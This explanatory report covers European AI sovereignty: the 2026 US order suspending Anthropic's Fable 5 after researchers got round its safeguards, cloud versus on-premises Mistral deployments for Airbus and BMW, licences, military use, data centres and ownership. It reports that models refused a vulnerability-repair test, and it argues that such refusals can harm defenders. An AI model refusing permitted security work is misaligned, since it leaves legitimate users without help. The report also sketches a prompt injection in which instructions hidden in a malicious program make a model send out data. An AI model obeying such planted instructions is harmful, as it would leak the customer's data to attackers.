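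American customers lost access too, although the order did not target them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explained that customers of all nationalities shared the same cloud service, so the only practical way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. According to Nachez's *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5*, AWS also withdrew the models in all its regions, so customers who had chosen a European region lost them too.

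Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could switch to a somewhat weaker one, though not always smoothly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned businesses to look for internal tools that called the suspended models, especially tools that automatically adopt the newest version.

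The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and feared that foreign users could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic disputed this account, and a person cited by Fortune said the company had only 90 minutes to respond.

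Anthropic also thought the finding trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests, in which several less capable models found the same weaknesses. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If those results are right, the order withheld very little that people couldn't get from other models. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by export lawyers at Centre Law Group, nevertheless finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that an official who suspects a dangerous leak will want to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

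### How access came back

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use the model again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with it that day on wider access to Mythos 5, including for Anthropic's international partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, although Anthropic said it would need longer to restore it on the big American cloud platforms.

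In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The company would look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so the agencies could test them before general release. It added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

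European customers regained access to the model, but Anthropic had tied itself more closely to the US government. OpenAI was affected too. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers".

### Did Washington have the legal power?

The government's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Kessler, the head of US export controls, said in remarks reported by S&P Global that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He defended the decision as an evaluation of the model's risks and said it "wasn't based on a phone call".

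Using a hosted model may not count as an "export", because the customer only sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. In addition, the letter covered every foreigner in the world, although it cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

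Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered the best argument that it is. Someone can train a copy of a model on its answers to enough questions, a technique called distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay found this unconvincing because export rules don't normally treat the possibility of laborious copying as a transfer. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

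These objections should give a European buyer little comfort, because a customer can lose access long before a judge decides whether the order was lawful. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, and the government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began.

### The prosecutor's email account

Europeans could already point to a cut-off involving ordinary office software. In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

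Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that Khan, the sanctioned prosecutor, had been disconnected, and said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout. These statements conflict less than the headlines suggested. Khan lost his account but the court as an institution kept its services, so it is wrong to say that Microsoft cut off the court. Outsiders can't establish whether Microsoft alone decided to disconnect Khan or arranged it with the court, so the claim that Microsoft cut him off is disputed.

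Sanctions restrict what American companies may do for a named person or organisation, whereas export controls such as the June order restrict who may receive a product. Airbus and BMW are not obvious targets for sanctions. The case worries Europeans because the target was a senior official of an international court to which almost all European countries belong. Chatelain raised it indirectly at the hearing in May 2026, when she said that the United States was using counter-terrorism legal tools to punish the court's judges.

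### What June means for the May agreements

The June order came two weeks too late to have influenced Airbus or BMW. Both companies could have known about the CLOUD Act, Carniaux's testimony and the dispute over Khan's email, but neither cited them.

The disruption was also modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for a manufacturer to build much around it, and companies already using Opus 4.8 could keep using it. Anthropic's American customers lost access to Fable 5 too, so they also had a reason to want a quick solution. They might not have that reason under a future order if AI companies learn to check users' nationality reliably, because the companies could then block foreigners and keep serving Americans.

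Even so, the episode set a precedent. Until June, warnings that Washington might switch off a commercial AI model were hypothetical. The French politician Bruno Retailleau could now cite a real case when he said that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". The government withdrew its order but did not give up its claim that it may treat access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud products that use AI.

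Nachez suggested that companies ask which of their critical uses could withstand an interruption, a more useful question than whether to abandon American suppliers altogether. The answer is probably different for Airbus and BMW. A sudden cut-off at Airbus could delay the paperwork for new aircraft or leave a defence customer without a tool it relies on, so the company's sovereignty requirement looks prudent after the June order. If BMW lost its crash model for 19 days, its engineers could presumably go back to analysing the results as they do now. That would be inconvenient, but probably not a reason to choose a supplier by nationality.

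## What does running the model on the customer's own machines protect against?

An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 has no immediate effect on a model that already runs on the customer's own servers. The supplier can't switch that copy off remotely, and it has no record of the customer's questions to give to a court. But the customer takes on work and risks that a cloud provider would otherwise handle, and its right to keep using the copy depends on the licence.

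Suppose an Airbus analyst finds an unfamiliar program on a computer in a military project and asks a language model what the program does. Airbus has named cyber investigation as a possible use of Mistral's models but hasn't described its systems, so the details below are illustrative.

### A question to a provider's remote service

The analyst pastes the program's code into a chat window. The provider's server has to decrypt the request to process it, so the provider is technically able to read the code, the question and the answer. A cloud company that rents servers to the provider may also be able to read them. The question is sensitive even without the code, because it reveals that Airbus has noticed the intruder.

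The provider can also stop the service because a government orders it to, because it suspends the customer's account or because it retires the model. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to AI services, lists the dates on which Mistral retires its models. Mistral gave users of Mistral Medium 3.1 about three months' notice in 2026, but it gave users of Mistral Small 3.1 only 24 days in November 2025.

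The provider also decides which questions the analyst may ask. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers on Mistral's own infrastructure to follow its usage rules. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits generating content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". A June 2026 version, quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, also prohibits creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities to compromise anyone's security. An analyst recreating an attack in order to block it could easily break these rules. Mistral's standard remote service is therefore a poor fit for Airbus's defence work, even though the supplier is French.

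American providers' safeguards cause a similar problem. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* reports a test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that a refusal, or a loss of access during an incident, can itself be a security risk. Mistral sells the alternative, but its argument is sound because a filter with access only to the request often can't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

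### The same question in a trusted cloud

In a trusted cloud, the analyst's question goes to a company that Airbus has chosen for its security and legal position. For example, Outscale's *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise* advertises Mistral's models on infrastructure that meets SecNumCloud 3.2, a French government security standard that also sets conditions on exposure to foreign law. Airbus's agreement with Scaleway could support a similar arrangement.

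Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply when a cloud company runs the model, Mistral does not access customers' questions or other data unless customers include them in a support request that the cloud company passes on, and it never trains its models on them. The cloud company's administrators may still be able to reach the data while the model processes them, unless sealed hardware of the kind Microsoft described to French deputies prevents it. Airbus has to trust the cloud company's staff, even though its supplier answers mainly to European courts.

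Both the cloud company and Mistral can interrupt the service. Mistral reserves the right to suspend a customer if the customer breaks the terms, fails to pay or could cause harm, or if the law requires it. The customer's rights also end automatically if Mistral and the cloud company end their agreement, which the customer can't control. Mistral does promise six months' notice before it discontinues a product, which is much longer than 24 days.

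Normally the cloud company and Mistral decide which version of the model to offer. A customer can avoid this by renting only the processors and installing its own copy. *Reference Architecture*, from the French cloud company OVHcloud, explains how to do this with a Mistral model of 123 billion weights, using four rented Nvidia H100 processors and a licence from Mistral. The customer then chooses the model, but OVHcloud still controls the machines.

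### The same question on Airbus's own servers

If Airbus runs the model on-premises, questions sent to it stay on the company's internal network. An Airbus server computes the answers and stores the logs. Airbus's administrators can read those logs, but no outside company processes the questions. Airbus also decides when to install a new version of the model. That can be useful for technical documentation, because a process that human experts have checked won't change just because the supplier updated its model.

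A foreign court could still demand the log from Airbus, which has American subsidiaries. But Airbus would know about the demand and could contest it, whereas a customer may never find out about a warrant served on its cloud company.

An on-premises server can still have an internet connection, which attackers, remote support and automatic updates can all use. An air-gapped server has no such connection, so staff check updates and then carry them in on physical media. The analyst also loses access to anything online. If the suspicious program contacts a web address, the analyst can't check whether a known group of attackers uses it, unless a colleague has recently imported a copy of the relevant database.

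| Set-up | Who can read the question | Who can stop the service | Who chooses the model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | The provider and possibly its cloud company | Either company, or a government with power over one of them | The provider |
| Trusted cloud | Possibly the cloud company | The cloud company, Mistral, or a government with power over one of them | The cloud company and Mistral, unless the customer installs its own copy |
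| Own servers, connected | Airbus staff and anyone they let in | Airbus; Mistral only by enforcing its contract | Airbus |
| Own servers, air-gapped | Airbus staff with access to the isolated network | Airbus; Mistral only by enforcing its contract | Airbus, which has to carry in each update |

Companies can mix these set-ups. Gerut reported that Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, described doing private work on the customer's premises and heavier computing at a site in the customer's country. The Airbus agreement also allows such a mix.

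### What Mistral installs

Customers can run a Mistral model on their own machines in two ways. A skilled team can download published weights and run them with free software such as vLLM, which Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends. Companies that also want tools for managing teams and users can buy a self-hosted version of AI Studio, Mistral's platform for building applications.

Mensch described the fuller version at the Paris Air Forum in June, in the discussion transcribed as *Airbus and Mistral AI*. He said the platform is "portable" and contains the models, connections to the customer's data and the screens employees use. At Airbus, the models can draw on plans, machine logs and parts lists. In the cyber example, the model could search the logs itself, so the analyst wouldn't have to paste them in. This would make the model much more useful, but it would need permission to read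 far more of the customer's data.

Mistral also sends engineers to work with the customer's experts. Mensch said they do this full-time, usually for several quarters, choosing problems and building systems and models to solve them. The two groups need each other because the engineers know what AI agents can do but not how to build an aircraft.

Mistral's visiting engineers complicate its promise of secrecy. Mistral AI's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), which announced its Munich office, described models on the customer's infrastructure with "no data leaving the organization". That can be true of files, but an engineer who spends a year on BMW's crash simulations will remember which methods worked, and Mistral hopes to serve other carmakers. Contracts can forbid the engineer to disclose BMW's secrets, but they can't easily separate those secrets from general experience.

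### Licences and the end of the contract

In the same announcement, Mistral wrote that its weights are "fully accessible to the customer". Customers with access don't necessarily own the weights, though, and what they may do with them varies a great deal from model to model.

Mistral Large 3 comes with the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and has no expiry date. A company of any size can download the model, adapt it and keep running it after it stops paying Mistral for anything else.

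Medium 3.5, the newer model on sale when Airbus signed, has a more restrictive licence. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes it as a modified version of MIT, another permissive open-source licence, and Thunder Compute, a company that rents out processors, notes that the changes exclude companies above a certain revenue. One such modified licence from Mistral AI sets the limit at $20 million a month worldwide and applies it to adapted versions of the model too. Larger companies need a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse. Airbus and BMW both exceed that limit many times over, so they could download an open-weight model under this licence but couldn't legally use it without Mistral's consent.

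Mistral relaxed its licence terms with Large 4, whose weights it published on 29 October. The new licence is free for companies unless they sell model hosting (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). A manufacturer can therefore run Mistral's largest model without buying a licence. Airbus would still pay for the platform, the engineers, custom models and its say in the roadmap.

The rules are much stricter for weights that Mistral supplies under contract. The standard terms for customers who buy through a cloud company or reseller took effect on 28 May, the day of the Airbus and BMW announcements. Mistral treats the weights as highly confidential and marks each customer's copy so that it can trace a leak. When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy, including versions it has adapted, and certify that it has done so. The customer keeps its own data, the answers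 it has received and anything it developed separately.

Airbus and BMW negotiated their own agreements, so these terms may not apply to them, but they show what to ask about. The main product of BMW's agreement is a model that learns from BMW's crash archive. If BMW had accepted something like the standard clause, it would still have its petabyte of data when the agreement ended, but it would have to train a new model. Faury's five years at Airbus raise the same question about whatever Mistral builds there.

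The model does not stop working when the contract ends. Mistral says its markings let it trace a copy but not access it remotely, so a customer that refused to delete the weights would still be physically able to use them. Mistral would have to enforce its rights in court, in Paris if the customer is outside the United States. This protects an air force in the middle of an operation better than an arrangement in which the supplier could switch the model off remotely. But a listed company like Airbus could hardly base its continuity plan on deliberately breaking a licence.

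### What remains exposed

The supplier keeps some rights over an on-premises installation. Mistral AI's (2026) published terms for products on customers' own infrastructure allow it to audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computer systems. Where a licence limits the number of users or machines, the customer must also report its usage every quarter. A defence contractor could hardly give a supplier's auditor access to classified servers, so Airbus probably negotiated narrower audit rights.

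The licence can also bind the customer to foreign law. Mistral's September 2026 commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, require customers to comply with all applicable export controls and sanctions, "including those of the European Union, the United States, and Singapore". The same revision removed customers' right to object to most changes and stay on the old terms for up to a year. Continuing to use the products now counts as accepting the new terms. A large buyer should be able to negotiate fixed terms for the whole contract, but a smaller one may lack the bargaining power.

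Staff can also undo the protection by accident. If an administrator connects the platform to an outside service, the customer gives Mistral's software permission to send that service the text users enter. Employees can share conversations through links that anyone who has them can open, though an outsider would presumably still need a way into the internal network. An attacker might also hide instructions to the model in the program the analyst is investigating. If the model follows them and has an outside connection, it could send data out. An air gap prevents this, but the model could still give the analyst a misleading answer.

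Mistral's software and the software that runs the processors both need repairs and improvements. Each update can fix a weakness or introduce one. Customers who delay updates to avoid new weaknesses also go longer without fixes for the old ones.

A model that is no longer updated also falls behind quickly. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28 to 41 percent. An old copy can still do what it did when Airbus installed it, which may be adequate for drafting maintenance manuals. Falling behind matters more in cyber defence, because attackers can use the newest models. On-premises deployment protects Airbus from a sudden cut-off, but if Mistral failed or lost access to new chips, Airbus would still feel the loss gradually.

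### The burden of running one's own processors

The model has to fit into the processors' memory. The gigabytes it needs are roughly the number of weights in billions times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. Medium 3.5 has 128 billion weights, which take up 128 × 16 ÷ 8 = 256 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least four of them. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves this to 128 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

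Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights. It needs 675 gigabytes of memory when compressed to 8 bits per weight, or 1,350 at the full 16 bits. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has about 1,130 gigabytes, so it can hold the compressed version but not the full one. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* likewise recommends a single server for the compressed model and several for the full one.

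Large 4 has a trillion weights and would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Mistral offers a version at roughly 4 bits per weight, which needs about 500 gigabytes and runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 processors, according to Stanciuc. The model uses only 52 billion of its weights for each piece of text, which reduces computation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next piece may need different ones.

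These figures cover only the weights. The processors also need memory for the text they are working on, and more when many people use the model or submit long documents. Airbus would want a spare server in case one failed. It might also have to keep its networks for civil aircraft, helicopters and defence separate. Three networks with two four-processor servers each would require 24 processors, and that may not be enough for all the engineers at busy times. Many of the processors would sit idle at night, whereas a cloud company can rent them to other customers.

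Airbus would then need people to install the servers, replace failed parts, control access and watch for intruders. Mistral AI makes customers solely responsible for configuring their own infrastructure and accepts no responsibility for interruptions or data loss on it. A small company could easily end up less secure than it was with a good cloud provider. Airbus is better prepared because it already handles military secrets.

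BMW may find it much easier to run its model on its own machines, because a model that predicts how metal deforms can be far smaller than one that writes and reasons about text. Mistral's latest crash model has up to 1.5 billion weights, which take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They would fit on an ordinary graphics card, although processing detailed crash data takes more memory. If BMW's model is of similar size, the company could run it almost anywhere, though training it on a petabyte of simulations is more demanding.

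### Control over military use

A supplier that hosts its own model can watch for forbidden uses and refuse requests. Once the model runs on an isolated military network, the supplier can't see how it is used. Mistral has mostly given up setting limits there. Its usage policy, which bans military content, exempts its open models and anything run on customers' or partners' infrastructure. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* confirmed that the exemption still applied in July 2026.

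Mensch defended this approach on principle. He told AFP that deployment choices "are not our business" and promised "total sovereignty over weapons operation". He also said that a defence ministry has considerably more legitimacy to decide than a technology company. In his view, a supplier has no standing to set rules for soldiers, who understand their own work and its risks. He called people who disagree "ideologues".

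Good arguments support his position. Voters can remove a government, and parliaments and courts can restrain it, but citizens have no such power over Mistral's executives. A company also rarely knows enough about a military operation to judge it. A supplier's veto is also a kind of kill switch, so a European ministry that worries about Washington cutting off its software would gain little by giving the same power to a company in Paris, whose owners and opinions may change.

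Those who want suppliers to set limits can answer that elections don't protect everyone. Foreign civilians can't vote in the country whose weapons threaten them, and an elected government can still order unlawful surveillance of its own citizens. Where legislators haven't written rules for autonomous weapons, deferring to the state means, in practice, deferring to the ministry that wants to use them. Anthropic tried to set such limits for the US government, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales to the Israeli and American armed forces.

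The supplier's technical knowledge is a stronger reason for limits. Mistral is better placed than a general to know that a model confuses one type of vehicle with another. It can respect the state's right to decide on the use of force and still refuse to supply a system for a task the system can't do reliably. Mensch seems to accept part of this. At the Paris Air Forum he said Mistral works with the French forces on actual cases, and the published summary of the discussion lists evaluation tools among the things Mistral provides.

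His promise of "total sovereignty" also goes further than Mistral's standard terms. The partner terms forbid customers to bypass a model's moderation mechanisms and let Mistral suspend a customer whose use "could cause risk or harm to Mistral AI, our users, or anyone else". Read literally, the suspension clause covers using a model in any effective weapon. Military contracts presumably replace that clause, but a buyer should check.

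Some limits are also part of the model itself. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests in the company's tests. This behaviour comes from training, so it is in the weights the customer receives, and the customer would have to retrain the model to remove it. Before the release, Mistral gave state authorities and selected partners access to the model with reduced moderation. Mistral therefore does decide who may do what with the model, but it does so before delivery.

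Mensch told AFP that the company's responsibility is "to choose who we work with". With an air-gapped model, that choice is almost Mistral's only safeguard against misuse, because it can't observe what the customer later does with the model or take the weights back. He also dismissed fears of AI escaping human control by saying that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them", but when a system runs on a military customer's own machines, only the customer can unplug it.

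## How European are Mistral's data centres, chips and owners?

Mistral's data centres are in Europe, but they use American-designed processors, and the company's investors come from three continents. How much this matters to a customer depends on where the customer runs the models. Most of Mistral's customers use their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Airbus can do the same, so Mistral's own infrastructure matters to Airbus mainly because Mistral trains its next model there.

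### Three sites and a target of one gigawatt

Mistral launched its infrastructure business, Mistral Compute, in June 2025. VentureBeat put the investment at €4 billion, for data centres in France and Sweden, with targets of 200 megawatts (MW) by 2027 and 1,000 MW by 2030. The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many processors they can run.

When it launched the business, Mistral AI argued that "two or three powerful companies" should not be the only owners of AI infrastructure. Mensch has since given a more commercial reason. CEOInterviews.AI's *Arthur Mensch*, a collection of interview excerpts, quotes him as saying that when computing power is scarce, "you don't want to have too much intermediaries" between Nvidia and the user.

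The largest site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It has 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which bring Mistral's total capacity to 44 MW, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks financing the project. Linklaters expected the GB300s to start operating in the second quarter of 2026, but VentureBeat reported that the site had been training models since early that year. Both are probably right, because Mistral received an older generation of Nvidia processors first. Those arrived in July 2025 and the GB300s in December, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*.

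On 28 May, the day of the Airbus and BMW announcements, Mistral presented a second French site, at Les Ulis, with 10 MW for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests). W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the date for full operation. Digital Realty (2026), an American company listed on the New York Stock Exchange with more than 300 data centres, announced the same day that it would host the machines on its Paris South campus. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) confirms that this is the Les Ulis site.

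An American landlord such as Digital Realty is less of a problem for secrecy than an American cloud company. It supplies the building, power, cooling and network connections but doesn't normally have access to the data its tenants process, so it would have little to hand over in response to a warrant. If the US government put sanctions on Mistral, though, Digital Realty might have to stop serving it. That is a remote possibility, and Mistral could move its machines to another building, but its customers would notice the interruption.

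The third site is at Borlänge in Sweden, where Mistral will lease capacity from the Swedish company EcoDataCenter. The €1.2 billion project is due to open in 2027, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). Datacenter Forum reported that EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the infrastructure, and that the site will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors. Mistral seems to be a tenant even at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The French firm Eclairion owns and operates that building, according to the blog of Digital Applied, a digital marketing agency. The blog is a weak source, but its account is consistent with VentureBeat's report that Mistral built the site with Eclairion. When Mensch says that an AI provider has to "own the full stack", he evidently means the machines more than the buildings.

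### Progress by December 2026

The two French sites total 54 MW, little more than 5 percent of Mistral's 2030 target. To meet its earlier target, the company would need almost four times those 54 MW by the end of 2027. Its public timeline ends in March 2026, when it took on its first outside customers, and doesn't show whether Les Ulis opened on schedule.

In August, Mistral began selling capacity in advance to help finance the rest. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that almost none of the planned gigawatt existed. Customers buy "European Compute Units", which commit them to spend on Mistral's infrastructure for around five years with no early exit. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, and the customers accept the risk that it builds late.

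The first five buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state's Caisse des Dépôts. Neither Airbus nor BMW was among them. Stanciuc pointed out that ASML is also a major shareholder, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company would be.

Mistral's best-known infrastructure customer is Microsoft, an American company. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026), Microsoft agreed on 21 July to use Mistral's processors in Europe for AI development and for its own cloud services, in what the two companies called a "multibillion dollar" deal. This is the kind of digital export that Mensch had called for in May, but it also gives a hyperscaler some of the scarce capacity that Mistral builds in the name of European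 independence. The customers Microsoft serves from those machines remain within reach of US law.

Mistral is also a partner in a separate, larger project that Nvidia announced in 2025, a campus near Paris with an expected capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. The other partners are Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates.

### A European loan for American processors

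In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) from seven banks. Five are French (Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis), HSBC is British and MUFG is Japanese. Linklaters called it Europe's first limited-recourse financing of AI processors. In such a loan, the banks rely mainly on the equipment and the income it earns for repayment, and have only limited claims on the borrower's other assets.

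No American bank took part in Mistral's €722 million loan, but much of the money goes to Nvidia, an American supplier. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*, reported that the loan pays for the Nvidia processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Dividing the loan by the 13,800 processors gives about €52,000 each, though the true price may differ because the loan may not cover the whole purchase or may also cover other equipment.

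### Chips and the plan to design one

Every AI processor that Mistral lists for its cloud comes from Nvidia, an American company. Buying from a second supplier would make Mistral less dependent on Nvidia, but hardly less dependent on the United States, because the main alternatives are also American.

Mensch and Lacroix seemed to disagree about whether Mistral should make its own chips. On 28 May, Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that Mistral would eventually make them, and that it should, according to a summary by DigitalToday. Eleven days later, in Aspen, Lacroix said it was a bit too early for a three-year-old company to think about designing a chip. Gerut reported that he would rather help young European chip companies, and would probably use a great chip if somebody else designed it.

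The two statements are consistent if Mensch was describing a distant ambition. Headlines that said Mistral was "considering" a chip made it sound nearer than either founder did. Mensch also gave cost as his reason, since an in-house chip could make each token considerably cheaper. He called Nvidia a great partner and, in DigitalToday's summary, didn't mention American export rules.

With its own chip, Mistral would control the design but would probably still depend on imports. Companies that design processors usually pay another company to manufacture them, and the most advanced factories are mostly in Asia.

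For now, the US government can affect how fast Mistral grows. Nvidia is an American company, and the Commerce Department can require a licence before it ships processors abroad, as it does for China. Washington has not used this power against France or Sweden. But its June order to Anthropic covered allies too, so a European company can no longer assume that being in a friendly country guarantees access to American technology. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* quotes Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, as saying in September that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers should not compromise their supply chain. He was explaining why Europe needs its own AI provider, but the advice applies equally to Mistral's purchases from Nvidia.

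### Who owns Mistral?

ASML became Mistral's main shareholder in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion for an 11 percent stake, according to École Polytechnique (2025), where two of the founders studied. In May 2026, Mensch told the French parliamentary inquiry that foreign investors held less than 30 percent of the company, French Tech Journal reported. It isn't clear whether "foreign" meant non-French or non-European. If he counted ASML, which is Dutch, as foreign, its stake would have made up more than a third of the foreign holding.

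His figure predates the €3 billion funding round of September 2026, which Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company, led together with the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

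Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the other investors in the round. The Americans include Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Nvidia and BlackRock-managed funds. ASML, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance also took part, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg invested for the first time. Microsoft is also a shareholder, according to Euronews (2026), but Bergqvist said it did not take part in this round.

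If the whole €3 billion bought new shares in a company then worth €21 billion, those shares made up 3 ÷ 21, or about 14 percent, of Mistral, and the earlier owners kept the other 86 percent. Foreigners had held less than 30 percent before the round, so their existing shares came to less than 26 percent of the enlarged company. Even if they had also bought every new share, they would own less than 40 percent. Their actual share must be lower, because several European investors took part. However Mensch defined foreign ownership, Mistral still has a domestic majority by that definition.

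### What a shareholding means in law

The CLOUD Act depends on control of the data, so an American shareholder does not bring Mistral's customers under it. An American court could order Andreessen Horowitz, a minority investor in Mistral, to produce its own papers, but such an investor normally cannot access Mistral's servers or order Mistral's engineers to copy a customer's files.

Having European shareholders doesn't put Mistral out of reach of American courts, and a French majority wouldn't either, because the company's links to the United States don't depend on who owns it. Its work for Amazon already gave it one such link, and since August it has also let customers choose to have their requests processed in the United States.

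Ownership matters more for the future. Investors can have seats on the board, influence strategy or push for a sale, and Mistral's legal position would change greatly if an American company bought it. The French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, which makes such a sale less likely. A defence customer could also ask for the right to end its contract, or to keep the model weights, if Mistral is sold.

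Nvidia both supplies Mistral and owns part of it. This may give Nvidia a reason to treat Mistral well when processors are scarce, but it would still have to obey an export order.

### Mistral models from American clouds

European customers can also buy Mistral's models from Microsoft, an American company. Under the July agreement, Microsoft offers them across its AI platform, in forms ranging from its cloud to "fully disconnected environments", according to AAP's *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*. If a carmaker uses the cloud version, its questions go to machines that Microsoft controls, so a US warrant could reach those questions even though a French company trained the model. With the disconnected version, the carmaker's exposure is much closer to that of an ordinary on-premises installation.

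Through this arrangement, Mistral gains customers who already use Microsoft and don't want another supplier. It also means that using Mistral doesn't by itself show that a company's AI is sovereign. BMW hasn't said where its crash model will run. The name of the cloud company would be more informative than Mistral's nationality.

### How the European Commission measures sovereignty

The European Commission has tried to turn these considerations into a test. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which set out the rules for a purchase of cloud services by the EU's own institutions, divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight.

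| Objective | Weight | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who makes decisions, where the financing comes from, and whether the provider could change hands |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, where processing happens, and who develops the AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans can run and support the service on their own, and how easily customers can leave |
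| Supply chain | 20% | Where hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open software and independence in processors |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Who monitors security and can apply repairs |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Use of energy and raw materials |

The Commission calculates a provider's Sovereignty Score by dividing its points on each of the eight objectives by the maximum available, multiplying each result by the objective's weight and adding up the eight figures. A provider that earned a quarter of the points for the supply chain, which has a weight of 20 percent, and full marks on everything else would get 80 + (0.25 × 20) = 85 percent.

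The Commission uses that score only to compare providers that have already passed a minimum standard, the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- **SEAL-0:** companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and foreign companies still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but the service has material foreign dependencies.
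- **SEAL-3:** foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

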